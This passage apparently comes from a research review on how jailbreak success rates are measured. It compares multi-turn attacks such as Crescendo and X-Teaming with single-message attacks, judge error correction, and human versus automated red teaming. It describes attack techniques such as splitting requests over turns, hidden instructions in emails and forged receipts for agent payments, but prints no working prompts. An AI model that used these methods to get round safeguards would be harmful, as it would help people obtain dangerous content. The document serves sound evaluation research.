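Crescendo's scores hardly changed, and its small gain on GPT-4o with fewer exchanges is probably due to chance. More attempts could still help Crescendo, because the generous setting allowed more retries within a conversation but not the ten separate conversations per goal that its developers had used. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message generator repeatedly, the success rate rose over the first few runs.

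The results also show that some goals are harder to achieve than others. If every goal had the same 15.1% chance with each actor, and the actors were independent, five actors would have succeeded on about 56% of goals against GPT-5. ActorBreaker succeeded on 35.2%, even though the generous setting also gave it more exchanges. Some goals probably fail with every actor, and a goal that fails with one is likely to fail with the next.

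The experiment changed the numbers of exchanges, retries, restarts and plans together, so we can't tell which mattered most. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues has the same limitation. It compared an attack that rewrites the request with a fixed fictional template on the open-weight model Vicuna 7B. The rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, and the template succeeded 32% of the time with one. With at most five replies each, the rates were 16% for the rewriting attack and 66% for the template, but the rewriting attack had also been cut from five starting points to one.

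### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report gives the number of attempts and explains what counts as one. For a multi-turn attacker, the report should give the limits on turns, retries, restarts and plans, and say whether refused messages that the attacker deletes count toward these limits. It should also state whether the percentage is a share of goals or of attempts, and when the attacker stops. The target model's temperature also matters because it affects how much repetition helps.

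Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting the success rate at several reply budgets and the rate for unaltered requests given the same number of replies. They also want researchers to repeat the whole test, since 100 replies within one run do not show how much the final percentage would vary between runs. Attacks that use the same number of replies can still require different amounts of computation, because some attackers also make many calls to other models.

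A usable report for the shop might read, "Given three conversations for each code, the attacker obtained six of the ten codes. Each conversation had up to ten turns, with no retries. The attacker obtained three codes in the first conversation for each code, and asking outright three times for each code obtained none." The shop could then see that repetition doubled the number of codes obtained and that the attacker did much better than a customer who simply asks again.

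Developers do not always publish success rates for different numbers of attempts. In a mid-2026 comparison of tests against hidden instructions, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score.

### When the any-of-K rate is the right one

An any-of-K rate suits a persistent attacker who needs to succeed only once. CAISI recommends testing several attempts where an attacker can easily repeat them, and Feng and colleagues argue that large numbers of attempts are realistic because attackers can automate thousands of them. The attempts can also come from different people. If fifty bargain hunters each try once for the staff code and the first to get it posts it on a forum, the shop is in much the same position as if one of them had tried fifty times.

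K, the number of attempts, should match what real attackers could do. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious conversations may face far fewer than 1,000 attempts from each user, although an attacker with many accounts can get around this. A very large K is also unhelpful for comparing two versions of a model, because the success rate approaches 100% for every goal with any chance of success. One attacker that Feng and colleagues ran against GPT-4.1 mini had succeeded on 83.7% of goals after 20 attempts, 98.8% after 200 and 99.97% after 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, a model that was twice as hard to attack might look almost the same.

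To benefit from repeated attempts, the attacker must also be able to recognise a success. Someone with fifty possible discount codes can try them all at the checkout, but someone with a hundred different sets of instructions for making a weapon, only one of them correct, may have no safe way to find out which one works. In the test, the judge identifies the success, so for goals like making a weapon, the any-of-K rate can overstate what a real attacker gains from persistence.

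## How much of the success rate comes from the judge?

An automated judge can miss a real success, as when the shoe shop's search program overlooks a code spelled backwards. It can also record a success that did not happen. If the attacker guesses the code and the assistant repeats the guess while declining to confirm it, the program finds the code in the reply and counts a leak.

### The two error rates

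The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge records as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it records as successes. If the true rate is the share of attempts that really succeed, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for one attempt per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 2%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The judge records 18 of the 20 real successes, but also 49 of the 980 unsuccessful attempts. The measured success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false positives.

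The same judge makes a vulnerable model look slightly safer than it is. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate is 56%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel. In this notation it is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), or one third for this judge. False positives therefore matter most for well-defended models, where real successes are rare.

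A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to determine how much its errors change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail in half of all attempts, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured success rate is 60% for the first model, because the judge mistakes more safe replies for harmful ones than the reverse, and 46% for the second, where it does the opposite. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

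### Correcting the estimate

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. Lee and colleagues take the formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

To find the judge's error rates, the tester needs a set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The real successes in the set give the TPR, and the unsuccessful attempts give the FPR. People have to read some replies that the judge rejected, because checking only the recorded successes cannot show how many real successes the judge missed.

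The number of labels needed depends on the judge and on the precision the tester wants. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the measured rate is 30%. The corrected estimate is zero because false positives alone would produce that rate. If the test is very large, about 200 labels split equally between the two groups narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points.

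Estimating a low success rate accurately takes many more labels. With the judge from the first example, estimating a true rate of 2% to within one percentage point would take about 2,400 labelled unsuccessful attempts, even if the tester knew the TPR and the expected measured rate exactly. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten successful and ten unsuccessful attempts, then concentrating on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For a well-defended model, that is usually the unsuccessful attempts.

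The formula works even if successes are more common in the labelled set than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That condition is hard to meet when the target models or attackers differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one labelled set across models without justification, and recommends publishing the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. It also warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the judge is weak. When TPR and FPR are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in either rate.

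### Errors accumulate over a conversation

A multi-turn attacker usually stops at the first reply that the judge records as a success. Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of 2% per reply and the assistant never reveals a code. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in ten replies is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With three such conversations per code, the chance is about 45%.

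Missed successes distort the success rate less than false ones, because the attacker continues after a miss and the judge may recognise the next success. A false success ends the attack, so no later turn can correct it.

The errors are probably not independent. If the judge misclassifies any discussion of the staff scheme as a leak, it will repeat that error in conversations about the staff code and seldom make it in others. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall on 2% of the codes, and the false success rate would stay at 2% however long the conversations were. But an attacker that uses the judge's scores to choose its next message may steer towards replies that the judge misclassifies, which could push the rate above 18%. To correct a per-goal success rate, people should therefore label complete attacks, including all retries and restarts, rather than single replies.

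*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how this kind of selection can inflate success rates, although it studied single-message attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. The labelers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the usual count but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of marked replies that were really harmful.

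They recommend collecting several replies that the judge marks as successes for each goal, instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of marked replies are real successes and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five marked replies is a real success.

The title refers to four other judges, which were right only slightly more than half the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. All the harmless replies had already fooled the first judge, so they were much harder to classify than typical ones, and the result does not mean that judges guess at random on ordinary refusals. Adding judges is still a limited remedy, because for some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

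### The same attacks under three judges

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects the success rates of multi-turn attackers. They recounted the results from their generous budget, where each attacker had used its usual judge, and this time counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. Two were the lenient yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the third was the five-point judge that the other attackers share.

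| Attacker | GPT-5, usual judge | GPT-5, all three | GPT-4o, usual judge | GPT-4o, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 64.8% | 43.4% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 74.2% | 64.8% |

On GPT-5, Foot-in-the-Door lost five sixths of its successes and Crescendo lost about a fifth. The two yes-or-no judges generally gave similar rates, but on Foot-in-the-Door conversations the Chain of Attack judge counted less than half as many successes as the Foot-in-the-Door judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may be overfitted to it, which inflates that attack's score.

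The lower figures may understate the true rates. If three judges each catch 90% of real successes and their errors are independent, all three will catch a given success only 73% of the time. An attacker with a lenient judge may also stop too early. If Foot-in-the-Door's judge accepts a vague answer on the third turn, the attacker never asks for the detail the stricter judges require, and the recount treats the attack as a failure even though it might have succeeded with more turns.

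Zhang and colleagues then combined the three-judge rule with their restricted budget of ten exchanges and no restarts:

| Attacker | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 25.2% | 59.8% | 39.0% | 59.1% |
| Crescendo | 18.3% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 63.5% |
| Chain of Attack | 11.3% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 40.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 10.7% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 7.6% | 17.6% | 22.6% | 28.9% |

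When each attack had a generous budget and its usual judge, Chain of Attack had the highest success rate on GPT-5 and Crescendo had the lowest, 57 points behind. Under the common rules, X-Teaming led on GPT-5, Crescendo came second, and the best and worst attacks were less than 18 points apart. Crescendo led on the other three models.

Most of Foot-in-the-Door's original score came from its judge, since the smaller budget alone lowered its score on GPT-5 by only about six points. ActorBreaker's score depended more on its budget, a difference readers could not have seen from the original percentages alone.

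### Judges checked against people

Comparing judges with each other cannot show which is right, so some researchers have compared them with human labels on multi-turn conversations. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns and had people label a sample of the results. They compared these labels with those from Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, and from a small general-purpose GPT model.

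| Target model | Llama Guard, agreement with people | Llama Guard, FPR | GPT judge, agreement with people | GPT judge, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 77.2% | 60.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 55.6% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9% | 17.8% | 88.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.2% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 2.4% | 45.6% | 2.4% |

Llama Guard agreed with people about equally often on the first four models, but its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this problem, in which similar accuracy hides different errors. The GPT judge did well on two models and very badly on two others. On DeepSeek-R1 7B it made no false positives, so its low agreement with people must come from missed successful attacks, and it caught at most about 13% of them. The same figures imply that people considered nearly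 nine in ten of the DeepSeek conversations harmful, so Llama Guard's 60% false positive rate is based on relatively few harmless ones.

Song and colleagues repeated the test with two more recent judges, which still disagreed, giving success rates of 73.5% and 43.9% on DeepSeek-R1 7B. On that model, one of the new judges agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of cases about financial crime but only 22% of those about unlicensed legal or governance advice.

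Rankings of target models may depend less on the judge than success rates do. *MJ* (2026) scored a multi-turn attacker with three judges on three sets of goals. The success rates varied somewhat, but mostly the same models were easy or hard to attack, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was much more resistant than the others under every judge. All these comparisons used the same attacker, which avoids the problem of attackers that come with their own judges.

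*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that combines text and images over three turns. The attacker's success rate against Llama 4 Maverick was 21.7% when judged by Llama Guard. Trained people labelled 1,000 of the conversations and found 27.4% to be successful, which the paper describes as aligned with the automated result. In a second test with single messages, the success rate was 13.7% when judged by Llama Guard, while people found successes in 6% of a sample of 250.

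The judge's rate was therefore too low in one test and too high in the other, and both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. A judge with a TPR of 49% and an FPR of 11% would give almost exactly these results in both tests. The real error rates may be different, and may not have been the same in the two tests, but a judge could miss about half of all real successes and still report a rate within six points of the human one. Mehrabi and colleagues do not report how often Llama Guard and the human labellers agreed on individual conversations, so readers cannot rule this out. Only one person labelled each conversation, so the check also does not measure how often people disagree.

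Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their automatic scorer written criteria for success, but its verdicts did not always match their own, so they manually ran the five attacks they analysed. They do not report how often the scorer was wrong, so readers cannot correct the 54.2% success rate it gave for the defended model.

### What should count as a success?

Even a judge that perfectly detects compliance gives a misleading success rate if some of the goals are harmless. Suppose two of the shop's ten codes are printed on a poster in its window. If the attacker obtains six codes including those two, the success rate is 60%, but the attacker has obtained only four of the eight secret codes, or 50%.

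Many of the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks can be answered without clearly breaking the AI companies' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues quote one from the adult content category that asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of all the requests, and with 80% or more in some categories. Chu and colleagues cited a success rate of over 80% on the ten requests about political activities as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses, but a helpful answer would clearly break that ban for only one of them.

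Partial answers are harder to judge because there may be no correct verdict. The shop's assistant might refuse to give the staff code but mention that it consists of a word and a year. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a reply as harmful at level 3 or above on its five-point scale, where level 3 means the model gives some relevant information with significant caveats. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, requires at least 4 on a similar scale, which means specific and mostly usable content. X-Teaming continues until a reply scores 5. The same conversation could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another without either judge making a mistake.

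Owiredu-Ashley had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score every reply in 15 conversations. All three gave at least a 4 to each of the four successful attacks, and they disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was firm or soft. This suggests that the judges are reliable in clear cases, but four successes are too few to estimate an error rate. The judges also saw only the latest reply. If the assistant reveals the code's word in one reply and its year in another, a judge that scores each reply alone may never record a success, even though the attacker has the whole code.

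An attacker can also lose track of its goal in a long conversation. In early trials of up to 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to do so after about 15 turns and copied the target model's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the model for its insights. A judge would correctly record no success in those turns, but that result doesn't measure how well the model resists a longer attack. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten turns and told the attacker not to adopt the target model's tone.

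Drift can raise the success rate if the judge does not compare the reply with the original goal. In the ActorAttack conversations with gpt-oss-20b, a judge that looks for refusal phrases would have counted most of the harmless final replies as successes. A general safety classifier could count an unsafe reply on a different subject as a success. Without the goal, a judge has to infer from the conversation what the attacker wanted, and *ObjexMT* (2025) tests how well models can do this with multi-turn jailbreaks. A tester can avoid the need for this inference by giving the judge the goal and the whole conversation, although *ObjexMT* cites evidence that models perform worse on long and complex conversations.

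## Do conversations reveal failures that single messages miss?

Many safety tests still send one message and judge one reply. If a conversation only gives the attacker more tries, testers could learn the same thing more easily by sending more single messages. But even repeated single-message tests would probably miss any failures that occur mainly in conversation.

### The case that they do

AutoAdv is an automated attacker that rewrites a harmful request to make it look legitimate, then rewrites it again in the same conversation if the target model refuses. Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, tested it on AdvBench requests, with Grok 3 mini writing the messages and GPT-4o mini judging the replies. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. People did not check the judge's verdicts on a large scale.

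The networking company Cisco found similar gaps on eight open-weight models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 single prompts, chosen at random from Cisco's private collection. These succeeded between 6.4% and 22.0% of the time, depending on the model. For the multi-turn test, they used 96 goals and five strategies, including Crescendo and role-play, in 499 conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages and also judged the results. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.9% to 92.8%. Chang and colleagues describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, but the increases for individual models range from 1.7 to 8.5 times.

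Cisco later tested 15 closed models, sending each about 2,000 single prompts. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report that the attack success rate rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.4% in conversation for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But three Amazon Nova models failed much less often in conversation. For Nova Lite, the attack success rate fell from 63.6% to 28.9%.

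The Nova results show a weakness in the comparison. An attacker in a conversation can stop after one message, so the best conversational attack should succeed at least as often as the best single message. Nova Lite's lower rate in conversation must therefore come from how Cisco tested it. The two tests used different prompts, and Conley and Chang selected prompts partly for their high success rates. The choice of prompts may also explain part of the gap for models that failed more often in conversation.

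### Extra turns as extra tries

An attacker that converses for five turns has five chances to make the model fail. AutoAdv stops at its first success, so its 86% success rate resembles the rate at which at least one of five attempts succeeds. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. That figure is an upper limit for repeated attempts, because some goals are harder than others. Even so, the rise from 35% to 86% does not by itself show that the conversation did more than allow extra attempts.

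The gap also depends on how good the first message is. In a second paper, also called *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) reported 95% success within six turns against the same model, a 24% improvement over a single turn. The single-turn rate must have been at least 71%, about twice the earlier figure. The second test used some different goals and a revised scoring formula, so the higher single-turn rate may not come entirely from better messages. When the first message succeeds 71% of the time, a conversation can add at most 29 points.

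The last column below shows the same calculation for Cisco's open-weight models. It gives the highest rate that ten independent single messages could reach, given each model's single-message rate.

| Target model | Single message | Conversation | Upper limit for ten single messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 74.3% |
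| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 86.4% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 48.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 53.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 81.1% |

Four models failed more often in conversation than ten single messages could explain, and Qwen3 exceeded that limit by 12 points. Extra tries probably don't fully explain these four results, unless the conversations had easier goals. The other four results are below the limit, and Gemma's is so far below it that ten different single messages might well have found more failures than a conversation did.

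The way researchers count successes can also favour long conversations. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored attackers on HarmBench goals both by the final reply alone and by any reply in the first ten turns. GOAT, which chooses among known techniques as the conversation proceeds, had an average success rate over five target models of 17.6% on the final reply but 63.0% on any reply. X-Teaming, which stops when its own judge reports a success, rose only from 52.2% to 60.1%. Feng and colleagues point out that counting any reply gives an attacker more chances the longer the conversation runs.

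An attack that succeeds on the third turn can reasonably count as a success even if the conversation then moves off topic, because a real attacker would already have the answer. But a fair comparison would give the single-message attacker the same number of replies.

### Fitting a conversation into one message

If the content of a conversation matters more than its turns, the same content should work in a single message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with a method they call M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"). They took 537 successful conversations by the human red teamers in Li and colleagues' study and combined the user messages from each one into a single prompt, using three fixed formats that preserve their order. They compared these prompts with the original conversations on four other target models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

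| Target model | Original conversation | Each single-message format | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise that single messages raised the success rate by up to 17.5 points, but this is the best of three messages compared with a single conversation. Individually, the three message formats raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. When only replies with the judge's highest harm score counted, single messages had lower success rates than conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of conversations reached that score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of single messages.

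M2S therefore shows that an attacker can sometimes condense what made a conversation work into one message, but not that anyone would have found that message without the conversation. In the shoe shop, a customer who has learned how staff purchases work can put all the right details in one message, but someone who has never talked to the assistant wouldn't know which details to include. Ha and colleagues also started only from successful conversations, so their rates do not measure how often an attacker starting from nothing would find a message that works.

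The comparison also put the conversations at some disadvantage, because the red teamers had written their messages in response to other models and could not adapt them to GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. Some tactics also work less well in a single message, such as asking a model to continue from its refusal when it has not yet refused anything.

*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) found a clearer advantage for conversation, using an attack that splits a harmful question into fragments. The attack succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro 52.7% of the time when the fragments arrived over several turns, and 35.1% when they arrived together. A single message written to look like a conversation, including typical model replies, succeeded 44.5% of the time. The researchers think the fragments are more likely to trigger the model's safeguards when they appear together.

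Other researchers have built matched pairs from the start. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes how to write a single-message attack and divide it into parts that each look harmless. Attacks that did not disguise the words rarely succeeded in early trials, so the researchers did not pursue them. Results from such pairs may therefore not apply to attacks in ordinary language.

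*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested nearly identical attacks as single messages and as conversations, and found average success rates of 21.0% and 24.1%. Results differed greatly between models. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. Against GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message, but a third worked only as a single message. A tester who uses only one form would miss some failures, even though the average success rates are similar.

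### Comparing attacks with equal calls

To separate the effect of conversation from that of extra tries, a tester would give a multi-turn attacker and a single-message attacker the same underlying language model, goals, target model, judge and number of calls to the target. Each message and its reply count as one call, even if the attacker later deletes the message. The single-message attacker would start a fresh chat for every message but keep a record of its failures, so that it can adapt to them too. The tester would also send the plain request the same number of times to measure the effect of repetition alone.

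Suppose the shop allows 30 calls for each of its ten codes. Asking outright 30 times gets one code, sending 30 differently worded messages gets four, and holding three conversations of ten turns gets six. Repetition accounts for one code, better wording for three more, and conversation for another two. If the separate messages had also gotten six codes, the shop would have no evidence that conversation helped.

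He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, come closest to this comparison. They used the same goals and judge for every attacker, although some attackers made many more calls to the target model than others. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo improve single messages over repeated attempts, while the other attackers in the table hold conversations. These are the results on HarmBench goals:

| Attacker | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
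|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (single message) | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (single message) | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |

On the first two models, AutoDAN-Turbo beat all three conversational attackers. On gpt-oss-20b, the single-message attackers almost always failed, while ActorAttack and X-Teaming succeeded on more than a third of goals. The attackers used different language models and different numbers of calls, so the gap may not come entirely from conversation. The comparison also lacks a baseline that repeats the plain request equally often. ActorAttack's result depends heavily on the setup, since its success rate was only 14.1% on the same model, with the same classifier, in the tests for *SEMA*.

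Song and colleagues also compared single messages with conversations on the same goals, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations exposed more failures. But one attempt at a six-turn script takes six calls to the model, while a single message takes one, so the difference could be due to the conversation, the extra calls, or both.

He and colleagues tested more directly whether earlier turns matter. They took conversations in which the attack had succeeded, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and had the target model answer the final message again. The new reply was safe in 47.1% of cases. If each turn were an independent try, removing an earlier one would make little difference. Some of the 47.1% is probably chance, because a fresh reply to the complete conversation might also have been safe. Still, the result supports the small Crescendo experiment with the swear word, in which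 the last message usually failed without the first.

An attacker can also do much of its searching before it attacks the target model. SEMA-Auto is a trained attacker that reads each reply and chooses when to stop. Feng and colleagues varied how harmful a reply had to be to count as a success in training. The attacker learned to finish in an average of 1.02 turns with a low threshold and 2.47 with a high one. The final reward, which measures how harmful and relevant the last reply was, stayed between 0.919 and 0.937. With enough training, an attacker that almost always sent one message therefore did about as well as one that averaged more than two. The attacker was trained against Llama 3.1 8B, and the result may not hold for models that resist single messages better.

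### How much do single-message tests miss?

Single-message tests can badly understate the worst-case failure rate of a model that resists single messages well. In He and colleagues' comparison, a developer who tested gpt-oss-20b only with PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo would have seen attack success rates below 4% on HarmBench goals and missed attacks that succeed about ten times as often. For models that often fail on single messages, a strong single-message attacker may find at least as many failures as a conversational one.

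Recent closed models resist both single-message and multi-turn attacks unless the attacker has trained against them. FlipAttack, a single-message attack that scrambles the request, succeeded on none of the HarmBench goals against GPT-5.4 and on 1.3% against GPT-6 Astra. The multi-turn attack Crescendo succeeded on 9.4% and 3.8%. After training against each model, SEMA-Auto reached 53.5% and 38.4% with one attempt per goal. Feng and colleagues did not train a single-message attacker against these models, so we can't tell how much of this success required a conversation.

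The size of the gap also depends on which techniques a test includes. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. In one set of tests, a technique using forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. All other techniques combined succeeded 9 times in about 36,000 single-message attempts and 18 times in about 34,000 multi-turn attempts. Multi-turn attempts therefore appear to succeed about 14 times as often as single-message ones when forged receipts are included, but only about twice as often when they are excluded.

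A one-shot success rate treats a conversation as one attempt, even though it may contain ten replies. The rate can therefore be much higher for conversations than for single messages, even if each reply is no more likely to be a failure. An any-of-K comparison avoids this problem if K is the number of calls to the target model.

None of these studies measures how much single-message tests understate the failure rate in ordinary use. Conley and Chang warn against reading their results as estimates of how common such failures are in the real world.

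## Do people find more failures than automated attackers?

The best-known evidence that people find more failures comes from the August 2024 study by Li and colleagues, whose conversations Ha and colleagues later condensed into single messages. The models and attack programs in Li's study are now old, but researchers still cite it for the gap between human and automated attackers.

### Skilled testers against six programs

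Most of the testers had helped examine at least three leading language models before their release. They worked in a chat window, could not see the model's internals, and could choose among three temperature settings.

Up to three people worked on each of the 240 HarmBench goals, for at most 30 minutes per person. If the first tester obtained only part of an answer, a second started over without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer then checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried, and another reviewer checked that attempt. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4o then also classified the reply as meeting HarmBench's criteria.

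The targets were four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, three of them publicly available. Of those three, one used circuit breakers and another used latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activity. The third used DERTA, which teaches a model to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start.

Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks against the same three models. They also calculated a combined rate, counting a goal as achieved if any of the six attacks succeeded.

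| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

The fourth target, CYGNET, was a closed commercial model. People succeeded on 70.4% of goals, while CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the tests may have given the model different instructions.

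More lenient judging of the human attacks does not explain the gap. GPT-4o could only remove successes from the human total, and it removed 6% to 12% of those the reviewers had approved. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o flagged the replies that looked harmful and a person checked them. The researchers also read 100 replies that GPT-4o had judged harmless and found no successes.

The gap is harder to interpret because the people and the programs also differed in how many turns they used. All six programs attacked with a single message, whereas 91.6% of the people's successes took more than one turn. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, would have been a much closer match, but Li and colleagues left it out because its developers had not yet released their code.

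Two further tests would separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns. One would limit people to a single message, and the other would use an automated attacker that holds a conversation. Li and colleagues suggest both for future work. They also say that their results do not show human red teaming to be superior, and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

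### A program that converses

In July 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo against the circuit-breaker model. They ran the attack 20 times on each of ten goals, with up to ten turns and ten deleted messages per run. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of runs.

This makes it likely that much of the 2024 gap came from conversation, since six single-message programs had barely dented the same defence.

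The 54.2% and the 51.7% that people achieved are close but measure different things. The human figure is a share of 240 goals, while the program's is a share of runs on ten hand-picked goals. Counted by goal, the program's success rate could be anywhere from just over half to 100%. In the 2024 study, people also checked each success, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on their automatic scorer.

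An automated attacker has since achieved an even higher success rate against circuit breakers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks on particular defences. In each session, the model wrote a prompt, read the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. With 32 sessions per goal, its success rate on HarmBench was 100%.

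This attacker had advantages that Li and colleagues' testers lacked. Its score depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to a harmful reply, which a person in a chat window cannot see. It also received the published description of the defence. But it revised single prompts and did not need a long conversation, so the 2024 programs scored low partly because they were weak.

### The same scenarios for people and a program

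The fairest direct comparison also comes from Nasr and colleagues, but it tests agent hijacking rather than jailbreak conversations. For example, a supplier's email to the shop might contain a hidden instruction telling the assistant to change a price.

The researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote the text to be planted, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. The automated attacker kept a pool of candidate texts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the promising ones. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and those scores determined which texts the attacker worked on next.

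The competition and the program had 29 scenarios in common. Each scenario combined a task, a model and usually a defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

Only three people tried every scenario. The best of them beat the program by about two scenarios, which could easily be chance, and the program beat the other two. All three were also unusually persistent among the many participants, so their results are weak evidence of how a typical tester would do.

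The 100% is an any-of-K rate with a very large K, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people had tried it. Most individual submissions failed. Against one of the defences, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model.

The program, by contrast, had one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped it a lot, because results varied widely between runs. More queries within a run would probably have helped less, since most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

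People also spent more time on some scenarios than on others, while the program worked in the same way on every one. Where a defence used a filter to detect planted instructions, the program received the filter's confidence score, but the participants did not know which defences they faced. The crowd still broke everything, which is good evidence that the program had missed some failures, but weaker evidence that a single skilled person finds more than a program does.

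### Who chooses to automate?

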